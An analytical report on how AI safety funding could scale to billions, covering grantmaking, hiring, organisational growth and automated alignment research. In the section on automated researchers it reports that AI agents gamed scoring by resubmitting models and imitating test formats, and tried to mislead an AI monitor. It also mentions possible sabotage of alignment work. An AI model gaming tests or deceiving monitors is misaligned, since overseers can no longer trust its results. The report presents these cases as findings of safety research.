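A company that sells security software or model testing could grow for years without another donation. But investors usually check whether a business will make money, and a profitable product may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Customers may also push a testing company to be lenient. Donors who invest therefore still need somebody to judge whether the work improves safety, and to keep checking as the business changes.

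### Which methods could handle billions

The table scales up each method's recent results to $1 billion a year.

| Method | Recent result | What $1 billion a year would take |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by staff | $23m per grantmaker at Coefficient | 43 grantmakers |
| S-process | $63m from 12 evaluators | 16 rounds of the same size |
| Lightcone Commons | $45m expected from 15 evaluators | 22 rounds of the same size |
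| Regranting | $2m from 13 people | 6,500 regrantors |
| Small open grants | $1m from 581 applications | 581,000 applications |

Regranting could grow if donors gave people larger budgets. Moving $1 billion would take 2,000 people with $500,000 each, which is what some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast grantmakers have, but only 50 people with $20 million each. Donors would then want to check those 50 about as carefully as a foundation checks its staff.

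The S-process and Lightcone Commons could plausibly each distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and perhaps $1 billion if the average grant grew several times larger. The algorithm can divide $1 billion as easily as $50 million, but the evaluators would still need to know enough about each project to judge it, and Mowshowitz's experience suggests that 200 applications are already too many for one person.

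Prizes and purchase commitments for a few measurable products could absorb $1 billion or more, and companies could absorb at least as much in investment if they found enough customers. Neither kind of funding is likely to cover much of the policy work and basic research that philanthropy supports today.

The field could reach $10 billion a year only if most of the money went out in large grants. It would take about 143 grants of $70 million, the size of Redwood's, which is fewer grants than Coefficient made in 2025. A single misjudged grant would then cost as much as 70 rounds of grantmaking.ai, so months of investigation would be worthwhile. Reaching $100 billion would take 625 grants the size of Resolution's, at $160 million each. Grantmakers could read that many proposals in a year, but very few organisations could use a grant that large.

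## How fast researchers and organisations can be added

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety at 113 organisations in September 2025, according to the most recent count. Roughly 600 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The count covers organisations found through web searches and Google's Gemini, and its staff numbers are estimates based on the organisations' websites.

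Technical staff have grown by about 21% a year since 2010, and the number of technical organisations by 24%. The person who counted the total of 1,100 people found only 400 in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year over three years, though some of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search. At 21–40% a year, the field would reach about 1,400–1,650 people by the end of 2026. Nobody seems to have checked this, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, lists a reliable headcount for 2026 as still missing.

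The 2025 count is too high for some organisations and too low for others. It includes the research group Apart twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 people, though a member of the centre would have said about 18. It lists only about 110 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined, well below the few hundred that Olson's column implies.

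It probably misses even more people at universities. One tracker, which uses AI to classify papers, identified 954 papers from 2026 on frontier AI safety, and dedicated safety organisations and funders were involved in only 150 of them. Many of the other authors presumably work on safety only part-time. Paying them to do more of it could expand the field much faster than training newcomers.

### From a first course to a research post

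Most newcomers to AI safety start with an introductory course, and 4,500 people have taken BlueDot's, several times the number who work in the field. Online courses are easy to expand because they need few senior researchers.

The next step is usually a fellowship, in which a newcomer spends a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. Zurek expects 2,000–2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. AI companies also run fellowships. In one project, Anthropic's fellows studied how a model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for owls, through seemingly unrelated lists of numbers.

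MATS has published the most detail about how it selects people. It received 2,203 applications for summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). A first screen removed about a tenth of them, and MATS then used an AI system's scores of applicants' materials to cut the rest to 804. Mentors ranked 189 people they would consider taking, and 126 received offers. MATS's acceptance rate fell from a third in summer 2022 to 5.7% in summer 2026.

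MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, each with about 120 fellows (MATS, 2026). It would then train about 360 people a year, compared with 446 in its first four years.

It is much less clear how many fellows find jobs. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in the field, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety organisations, but these figures cover only one programme. Its 2025 alumni survey had only 123 replies, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, found that most of those working in AI safety were at non-profits. But it covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to do so.

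The 80% figure cannot hold for every programme if the other numbers are roughly right. It would mean 1,600–2,000 new people in 2026, more than the whole field had in 2025. Growth of 21–40% would add only about 300–600 in 2027. Some fellows go on to a second fellowship, and others work at universities or companies that the count misses. Many of the rest probably don't find a job in the field, which suggests there are more trained newcomers than organisations can hire.

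### Why experienced people are scarcer than applicants

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what limits hiring. They mainly said that technical organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors. A good supervisor can take on only a few newcomers before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations prefer to hire people who can already choose a research question and work on it alone. They also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, because they don't want to spend a year supervising the wrong person. A few larger organisations could have supervised more staff but had internal limits on headcount.

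AI tools have made this worse for beginners. Experienced engineers notice when an AI system writes badly designed code, but juniors often accept it. The organisations also expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

Mentoring limits how fast the field can grow. In a simple model where each senior researcher trains *k* juniors at a time and a junior takes *T* years to become senior, the number of senior researchers can grow by a fraction of about *k*/*T* a year. MATS has about 1.2 fellows per mentor. If that ratio were typical and juniors needed four years, the field could grow by 30% a year, close to its actual rate. With three juniors per senior and three years of training, it could double every year, but only if nobody left for an AI company and supervision stayed as good.

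There may be more potential mentors than the interviews suggest. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 cohort. Some of the people it turned away could presumably supervise a capable newcomer, even if they fall short of MATS's standard.

Organisations also need research managers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a substantial bottleneck, because the job takes some knowledge of AI safety as well as people skills and management experience. Zurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. The field could therefore recruit managers from other sciences or from software companies, who would need months rather than years to learn the subject.

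Operations staff are hard to find too. A group without a capable head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers, however much money it has. Some operations jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the organisation's expectations. Employers want long experience and a commitment to preventing AI catastrophes, and they mostly find committed beginners or experienced people who don't share their concerns. An organisation that stopped requiring this commitment for its finance or legal posts could fill them from the ordinary job market.

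### Pay at non-profits and AI companies

Some non-profits now pay salaries that would be normal at a technology company. Manifund reports that the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process is offering engineers $250,000–350,000 and a product manager $100,000–150,000. Fellows in MATS's autumn cohort get $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic often advertised salaries of about $300,000–500,000 for safety researchers, not including shares.

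The shares make a far bigger difference than the salaries. Anthropic's match for employees' pledges is limited to half of an early employee's stock and a quarter of a later hire's. If the estimated $23 billion of pledges is all within those limits, the employees who made them must hold at least $62 billion of shares at $95 each, or about $79 billion at the 3 December price. That is roughly $30 million per participant, which a non-profit engineer on $300,000 would take 100 years to earn. But a few very early employees raise this average, and someone who joins Anthropic today gets shares at today's price and can't expect them to rise twentyfold again.

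Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays well above what is usual at non-profits and universities but won't match the equity at leading AI companies. It can still compete for people who dislike working for those companies or have already made enough money. Many Anthropic employees will be able to sell most of their shares by May 2027, and some may then prefer independent research or want to start an organisation. Anthropic's listing could therefore free up some of the senior people donors need to hire, as well as giving donors more money.

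In the short run, higher pay mostly moves researchers between organisations. Most of Resolution's first staff came from Timaeus and from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute, so it initially added few people to the field. The institute's team had been running the Alignment Project, and losing its leaders may be one reason a second round of grants is unlikely this year. Resolution acknowledged in its launch post that it might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It also said it didn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so it won't train many replacements.

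Higher pay adds researchers when it attracts people from outside the field, such as mathematicians and software engineers, or keeps someone from leaving it. It is an expensive way to add them if existing staff get the same rise. The 2025 count includes about 850 people outside AI companies and governments. Paying each of them another $100,000 would cost $85 million a year, enough to employ 170 more researchers at $500,000 each.

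### How many people the money could employ

A technical researcher's full yearly cost is, at a reasonable guess, $500,000. That could cover $250,000 in salary, $50,000 in taxes and benefits, $100,000 for an office and a share of managers' and operations staff's pay, and $100,000 for computing. The computing figure is close to the $8,000 a month that MATS gives its autumn fellows. Policy researchers cost less because they need little computing, and many academics are paid less.

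The table shows how long the field would take to grow from an assumed 1,500 people at the end of 2026 to the size that each sum could support.

| Yearly funding | People at $500,000 each | Years at 21% growth | Years at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2,000 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 20,000 | 14 | 8 |
| $100 billion | 200,000 | 26 | 15 |

The field would have to grow 2.4-fold every year to employ 20,000 people by the end of 2029, and fivefold every year to employ 200,000. Groups that use a lot of computing power could cost $1 million per person. At that cost, the same money would support half as many people, but spending $10 billion a year would still require hiring 8,500 more people in three years.

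Funding has already grown faster than the workforce. Roughly 1,200 of its 1,500 people work outside AI companies and governments. At $500,000 each, they would cost about $600 million a year, about a third of the $1.85 billion that funders expect to commit in 2026. Much of the rest is for later years of multi-year grants, and some will pay for computing, courses and events. But organisations will have to hire quickly in 2027 and 2028 to spend the money as planned.

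### Organisations that are growing quickly

Several of the organisations that funders most want to expand have published their plans.

| Organisation | New money | Planned growth |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $108m, plus up to $52m depending on hiring and computing needs | 40–80 staff by mid-2028 |
| Redwood Research | More than $70m over two years | – |
| Epoch AI | $68m over three years | Roughly three times its capacity |
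| FAR.AI | More than $30m committed in 2025 | From 15 to over 30 researchers during 2026 |
| BlueDot | $25.6m over three years | More courses, and about $11m of its own grants in 2026 |

Coefficient Giving can keep up to $52 million of its grant to Resolution for something else if Resolution can't find enough good researchers. The $108 million base could pay 60 people $500,000 a year each for more than three and a half years, but it will probably run out sooner because Resolution plans to spend heavily on having AI systems do research. If that works, Resolution wants to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million. It would then be one of the few safety groups able to use $1 billion, mostly without hiring more people.

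Resolution also plans to give a handful of research directors their own teams and a lot of freedom over hiring and research. This should help it avoid some of the delays of a large organisation and let several directors recruit at once. But each director has to be someone who could otherwise run an independent group, so the structure uses up the people who are hardest to find.

Redwood's grant is worth about $35 million a year, enough to employ 70 people at $500,000 each. Redwood had 10 people in the 2025 count. It may spend much of the money on computing power, but if most of the money goes to staff, Redwood will have to grow several times larger in two years while its senior researchers keep doing the work that won the grant.

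Epoch's plan to triple its capacity looks easier. Its grant comes to almost $23 million a year, and it had 25 people in the 2025 count. If tripling its capacity means employing 75, the grant alone would provide about $300,000 a year for each. Coefficient Giving expects Epoch to expand its data collection and testing and to add work on the economics of AI, so Epoch can hire economists and data specialists who have never worked on AI safety.

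FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, contributes more to the supply of researchers than its own hiring suggests. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it also plans to train more than 20 fellows a year and start a team on technical questions in AI policy. BlueDot can grow with even fewer senior researchers, since it mostly teaches beginners and makes small grants. But if BlueDot taught twice as many beginners without an increase in mentors, the main result would be more people waiting for fellowships.

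If Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and FAR.AI all succeed, they might add 150–200 people over the next two or three years, some of whom will come from other safety groups. To employ 20,000 people, the field would need about 330 groups of 60. The average organisation in the 2025 count had about 10 people.

### Project Tailwind

Most of the additional organisations would have to be newly founded. In December 2025, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that no significant project was working on most of the things that could make advanced AI go better, and that funders received no promising applications for most of them. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave.

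Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who would start such projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". Besides an open call, it is using talent scouts, approaching people directly and paying a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It is particularly interested in staff at the leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant:

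| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | 9–18 months to test an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months to launch and expand |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Establishing a large organisation or expanding a proven one |

Founders don't need a registered organisation for the first stage, and they can pay themselves competitive salaries. The strongest candidates go straight to a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. It will also consider public benefit corporations and proposals for new teams inside existing organisations. A new team may be better when a project depends on expertise or relationships that would take years to build.

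An organisation that started with a pre-seed grant in January 2027 and used the full time at each stage would be ready for the largest grants between April 2029 and July 2031. Coefficient lets founders apply for more money after as little as three months, so a very successful group could be ready by 2028. But most groups founded through Tailwind will probably still be small in 2029. A $20 million seed grant that lasts 18 months provides about $13 million a year, so spending $10 billion a year would require 750 such grants at once.

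Zurek guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few of these have much effect. Catalyze Impact, which helps founders get started, had 11 organisations in its pilot programme in the winter of 2024–25. Zurek found no solid evidence that founders are scarce, and thinks there may be enough of them but too little support. Tailwind should help to show which is true, because if it offers generous funding and still gets few good proposals, then founders are scarce.

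### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of academic medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, an increase of about 15% a year. Over the next few years, the budget grew more slowly than the cost of research.

Universities had built new laboratories and hired scientists who were expected to cover much of their own salaries from grants. During the doubling of the NIH budget, yearly applications for research project grants rose from about 24,000 to 35,000, and about 30% succeeded. Applications kept rising afterwards, to about 46,000 in 2006, as scientists in the new laboratories and the people they had trained looked for money. NIH made about 9,100 new awards that year, down from 10,400 in 2003, because most of its budget was already committed to grants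 from earlier years. The success rate fell to about 20%.

The growth in applications lowered the success rate more than the drop in awards did. If scientists had sent in only 35,000 applications in 2006, about 26% would have succeeded.

Young researchers gained little from the doubling of the budget. By the mid-2000s, scientists with a PhD were about 42 on average when they won their first major independent grant, compared with about 36 in 1980, and the doubling did not reverse this rise. Students who had started a PhD while the budget was growing finished just as grants became harder to get.

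The doubling still paid for a lot of research, and NIH made nearly 40% more new awards in 2003 than in 1998. The trouble came mostly because the budget suddenly stopped growing after universities had made plans that depended on further growth. AI safety groups could easily make the same mistake. Their funding is growing much faster than NIH's did, one funder provides more than half of it, and several of their largest grants run out in 2028 or 2029.

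The field is less exposed in other ways. A fellowship takes about three months, whereas a PhD takes at least five years, so the supply of new researchers can adjust sooner. People who know how to train and test AI models can also find other well-paid jobs more easily than most biologists can. That would protect them if funding fell, but many would probably go to AI companies and not come back. A donor who expects the most dangerous period to begin before 2030 might reasonably accept a painful contraction in the 2030s in return for more research now.

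Donors can also prepare for a fall in funding better than Congress could, because they don't depend on a yearly budget vote. If a group of 60 people costs $30 million a year, a donor could set aside another $30 million at the start. The group would then have a year to find other funders or close projects in an orderly way if the next grant didn't arrive.

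## Research plans and computing power that money can buy

A shortage of good projects could also limit what AI safety groups can spend. Funders have found uses for more than $1 billion in 2026, but it is less clear how the field would use $10 billion a year. That depends largely on whether AI systems can take over part of the research, because donors could then buy computing power instead of waiting for new researchers to learn the work.

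### What technical grants pay for

In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 areas of technical research. It sorted them into five groups:

- Attacks on models and defences against them (five areas), including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training.
- Sophisticated misbehaviour (five areas), for example a model that only pretends to accept its training.
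- Model transparency (seven areas), which mostly means working out what a model is doing from its internal workings.
- Trust from first principles (two areas), such as estimating how often a model will do something very rare.
- Alternative approaches (two areas), including new ideas for aligning AI systems far more capable than people.

Applicants to Open Philanthropy's call only had to send 300 words at first. The grants could pay for computing, a project of 6 to 24 months, a new academic's laboratory or a whole new organisation. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. Demand seems to have been high, since Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding rose by $111 million that year, although not all of the increase came through the call.

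*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified 68% of the technical grant money recorded for 2024 as funding for evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for everything else fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. The analyst worried that the field would learn when dangerous systems appeared without being able to do anything about them. The fall may be partly due to timing, because a few large grants can change totals this small, and most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for benchmarks. Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the tests these grants funded.

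Nobody seems to have repeated this count for 2025 or 2026, but the largest new grants suggest that the mix has changed. Coefficient gave about $308 million in total to Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and Jacob Tsimerman's institute. More than half is for Resolution's alignment theory and related experiments, 23% is for Redwood, and 22% is for Epoch, the only one of the four that mainly measures AI progress. Coefficient chose to publicise these grants, so they may not be typical.

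### Does the field have enough good plans?

The Counterfactual (2026), in an essay on how to spend the new AI wealth, argues that a research field of a few thousand people can't use billions of dollars well. It proposes putting most of the money into media campaigns and political organising, where professionals already know how to spend it. Its best example is military use of AI, because better alignment research won't create rules on when an army may rely on an AI system to choose targets. But the essay also describes a well-reviewed documentary about AI, with an Oscar-winning director, that earned only $713,480 in American cinemas, so paying for a good film doesn't guarantee an audience. American charities also can't pay for election campaigns, so much of this plan would need a different kind of donation.

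*Why We Need More Shovel-Ready AI Notkilleveryoneism Megaproject Proposals* predicts that if money became abundant, talented people would follow it, and the shortage would instead be of detailed proposals naming people who could start within weeks. The author hadn't written such a proposal and felt unqualified to do so.

Coefficient Giving also sees gaps. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares AI with aviation, which has incident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors and deposit insurance. These comparisons show what kinds of institution are missing, but someone still has to work out what an AI incident investigator would do. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* goes further by listing projects, each of which one of its grantmakers wants to fund.

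Plenty of known work lacks money. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars that Good Ventures gave to AI safety. Some were conservative policy groups that didn't suit Good Ventures. Others were organisations that wanted only a minority of their budget from any one donor, so a dollar from someone else could allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. In both cases the plans already existed but needed other donors. Coefficient was trying to recruit donors at the time, and it has since roughly tripled its own giving. But in September 2026 it still expected to turn down good proposals, and said there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

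The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different amounts of money. The unfunded projects that people can name are fairly small. The 58 that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but couldn't fund would have cost about $1.8 million, and the five organisations that could each use another $10 million would take $50 million in total. Hundreds of similar cases would add up to only a few billion dollars. None of the optimists has published a list of research projects that would cost $10 billion a year.

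### Work that needs large sums

Experiments on large models are expensive because they need many processors. If Nvidia's H200 chips rent for $3 an hour each (an assumption, since prices vary), 1,000 of them would cost about $26 million a year. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, even with a grant of up to $160 million. Nvidia's gift of computing time could let British academics try bigger experiments.

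Independent researchers may also need secure computing facilities, because AI companies could refuse to share their newest models with a group that can't protect them. Resolution gives this as a reason to build one large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many research teams. Nobody seems to have published a price for such a facility. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* suggests paying AI companies to improve the physical security of their data centres. That could use up a lot of money, but companies already have commercial reasons to prevent theft, so donors might pay for security that the companies would have bought anyway.

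Independent testing of leading models is cheaper. Epoch's grant comes to about $23 million a year, and only part of it is for testing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for inspections between AI companies is $5–20 million. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million and add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million. Reaching $20 million would therefore take $10 million from other funders.

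In mathematical verification, Theorem develops ways to prove that code written by AI is correct. Coefficient supported Theorem when it was a research non-profit. It is now a start-up with private investors, so customers may end up paying for some of this work. Proofs about AI models themselves are much harder. Resolution hopes to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour very unlikely, given enough training and data. The proofs will rest on simplifying assumptions, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove the same for real neural networks.

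Biological and cyber defence could absorb the most money, since they involve equipment and software for whole societies. Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. *Preparing for Launch*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that dangerous abilities will spread quickly whatever the rules are, and that the safety field has paid too little attention to technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

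| Kind of work | Published cost | AI safety under a strict definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on large models | None for large training runs | Yes, if they study safety |
| Secure computing facilities | None | Only when safety researchers use them |
| Independent testing | $68m over three years (Epoch AI); $5–20m (inspection prize) | Mostly |
| Mathematical verification | $10m to start Tsimerman's institute, which covers safety mathematics more broadly | Only when it concerns AI systems |
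| Biological and cyber defence | More than $150m in 2026 (Coefficient, biological only) | Mostly not |

A strict definition of AI safety therefore excludes the work that could most easily use billions of dollars, such as protective equipment and software upgrades. A donor who counts this work as AI safety could spend $10 billion a year without finding many new alignment researchers.

### Ten alignment failures and a team of AI agents

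AI systems that do research could change this, because funders would need fewer people to turn money into research. The best evidence so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored).

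For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Each agent read the survey and the others' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A separate AI monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
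4. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect test result it closed. If a model scored 40% on a test before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43%, instead of 63%. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

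Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved all ten behaviours, with the best methods closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

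For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability.

The contest was uneven. People got one attempt and couldn't see how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, averaged over six researchers. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that people could refine the methods that agents find.

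Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their results, possibly because the agents already had the relevant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, so the agents were mostly improving known ideas.

In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 chose its solution using the same kind of simulated conversations that the researchers used to score it. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence about behaviour that those conversations don't cover.

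The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases they resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. In the other cases they imitated the format of a test in their training data or tried to mislead the AI monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The study calls for some caution because two of its three authors have ties to Anthropic and it makes the company's models look useful. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The final title is less bold and more accurate, because the method depends on having good tests for the problem.

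### What people still have to do

Someone has to decide which failures matter and build the tests. When the agents improved their score on only one test, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, so each failure needed several good tests. A new or rare failure has none. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive.

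Checking results is harder still when no test can settle the question. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. The AI could sabotage the work, or people and AI together could fail to find a solution. But Bowkis and colleagues worry most that the research could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then go ahead with a dangerous system because they believed it was safe.

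Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the paper, and his organisation, Resolution, is making the biggest bet on automated research. It plans to use theory and experiments to check each other, since an idea that passes both is less likely to be wrong. Resolution still relies on experienced researchers to choose which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and says AI systems don't yet match their judgement. It also admits that automation may not work in time.

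### A laboratory's yearly computing bill

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid researchers. The $4 covers the use of Claude but not the chips for training. A fuller figure is available for the experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine agents looked for ways to supervise stronger models with weaker ones. Claw Times, a news site, reports that the computing cost $18,000 in total, or about $22 per agent-hour. This figure is a starting point, but it is second-hand and based on one small project.

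At $22 an hour, an agent that runs all year costs about $193,000. Suppose a laboratory has 60 staff, the middle of Resolution's planned range, and 40 of them are researchers who each supervise ten agents. The 400 agents would cost $77 million a year. Staff and offices would add $24 million, at $400,000 per person (the earlier estimate of $500,000 minus its allowance for computing). The laboratory would need about $101 million a year, so $10 billion would fund 99 such laboratories for a year.

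| Agents per researcher | Computing per laboratory | Total per laboratory | Laboratories for $10 billion | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8m | $32m | 315 | 18,900 |
| 10 | $77m | $101m | 99 | 5,900 |
| 100 | $771m | $795m | 13 | 750 |

With ten agents per researcher, the field would have to grow by about 58% a year to employ 5,900 people by the end of 2029. That is faster than it has grown so far, but much easier to achieve than more than doubling every year. With 100 agents per researcher, the field already has enough people. If Resolution raises at least ten times its original target, as it hopes to, the money would pay for one laboratory of that size for one to two years.

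Cheaper agents would make $10 billion harder to spend. If each agent cost $4 an hour, the laboratory with 400 agents would cost $38 million a year, and donors would have to fund 263 such laboratories to spend $10 billion in a year.

A researcher could also struggle to keep up with so many agents. In the August study, each agent produced a scored method about every 1.6 hours. Ten agents working all year at that rate would produce almost 55,000. A researcher who spent 1,800 working hours doing nothing but reading them, at ten minutes each, could read about a fifth, or 2% of the output of 100 agents. This is not a problem where tests can pick out the best few methods automatically. For research that people have to judge, most of the extra computing would produce work that nobody had time to check.

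## Dependence on a few donors and on AI companies

One couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides nearly half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Most of the money that could make the field less dependent on them would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that many safety groups examine. Some groups turn down money to protect their independence, which limits how fast they can grow.

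### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving's share of the total in Manifund's list falls from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) rises from about 1.8 to 3.0.

The real improvement may be smaller, because the calculation depends heavily on rough estimates of giving by the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis. If those four give only half as much as expected, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be about 65%.

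Coefficient's share also differs slightly from Moskovitz and Tuna's, because Coefficient has other donors and Moskovitz gives through other funds. He provides 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If other donors supply a fifth of Coefficient's money, as they did in 2025, the couple will give about $830 million to AI safety in 2026, or 45% of the listed total.

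When one funder is this large, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving made this point in 2025, when it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It had been slow to fund technical safety research, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made grants in the meantime. But that fund gave about $15 million in 2025, so it could make up only a small part of the shortfall.

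Several of the field's main funders also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also took part. Funders connected to these investors, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about 77% of the 2026 total. Some of the investors may have sold their shares since, and much of their money comes from elsewhere, but a fall in AI shares could still hurt several of these funders at once.

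### What happens if AI shares fall

TNW argues that the budget for checking AI companies now depends on what investors think those companies are worth. Canelakes calculated that Anthropic's charitable pools, even excluding the founders' pledge, lost about $12 billion in value in the two trading days after the company's stock market debut. That is more than six times what funders expect to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

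TNW also warns that money for audits would shrink just as the case for them became stronger. That would be true if a serious accident caused the crash. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, the field would have less money but probably more time.

Even Coefficient's budget may depend on Anthropic, because Moskovitz and Tuna moved shares in the company into a non-profit in 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake was worth $7.7 billion in May 2026 and would be worth about $16 billion at the 3 December price. The couple and their foundation hold roughly $21 billion in total. The stake could be much smaller than 0.8%, but if it is that large, a fall in Anthropic's shares would noticeably reduce what the couple can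 give.

AI safety lost a major donor suddenly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives, had opened that February. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. By September it had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

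Some recipients never got money they had planned to spend. Others had to give money back, because American law lets the managers of a bankrupt company try to reclaim gifts it made in the two years before its bankruptcy. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $27 million. Longview had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. There seems to be no public tally of how much of the $160 million the fund paid, how much it cancelled and how much creditors recovered.

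FTX had used its customers' deposits, so its creditors had a claim on money it had given away. A fall in Anthropic's share price would not give anyone such a claim on completed gifts of its shares. But it could leave promised donations unpaid, as FTX's collapse did, because Anthropic's founders can revoke their pledges and employees may give less.

Selling even some of the shares early makes a donor's promises much safer. Suppose a donor has $1 billion of Anthropic shares at the 3 December price and has promised $100 million a year for five years. If the price immediately fell to $50, the shares would be worth $413 million, enough for only four years. If the donor had already sold half the shares and kept the cash, they would have $707 million, more than enough for all five years.

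Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, already holds a broad mix of investments. Protos reports that its latest available tax filing lists hundreds of public stocks among $10.1 billion of assets. Such a foundation can also keep its grants steady after a crash by paying out a larger share of what is left. If it normally gives away 5% of its assets a year and they lose half their value, it can give away 10% for a while. But most of the new donors can't diversify yet because of the lock-up on their Anthropic shares.

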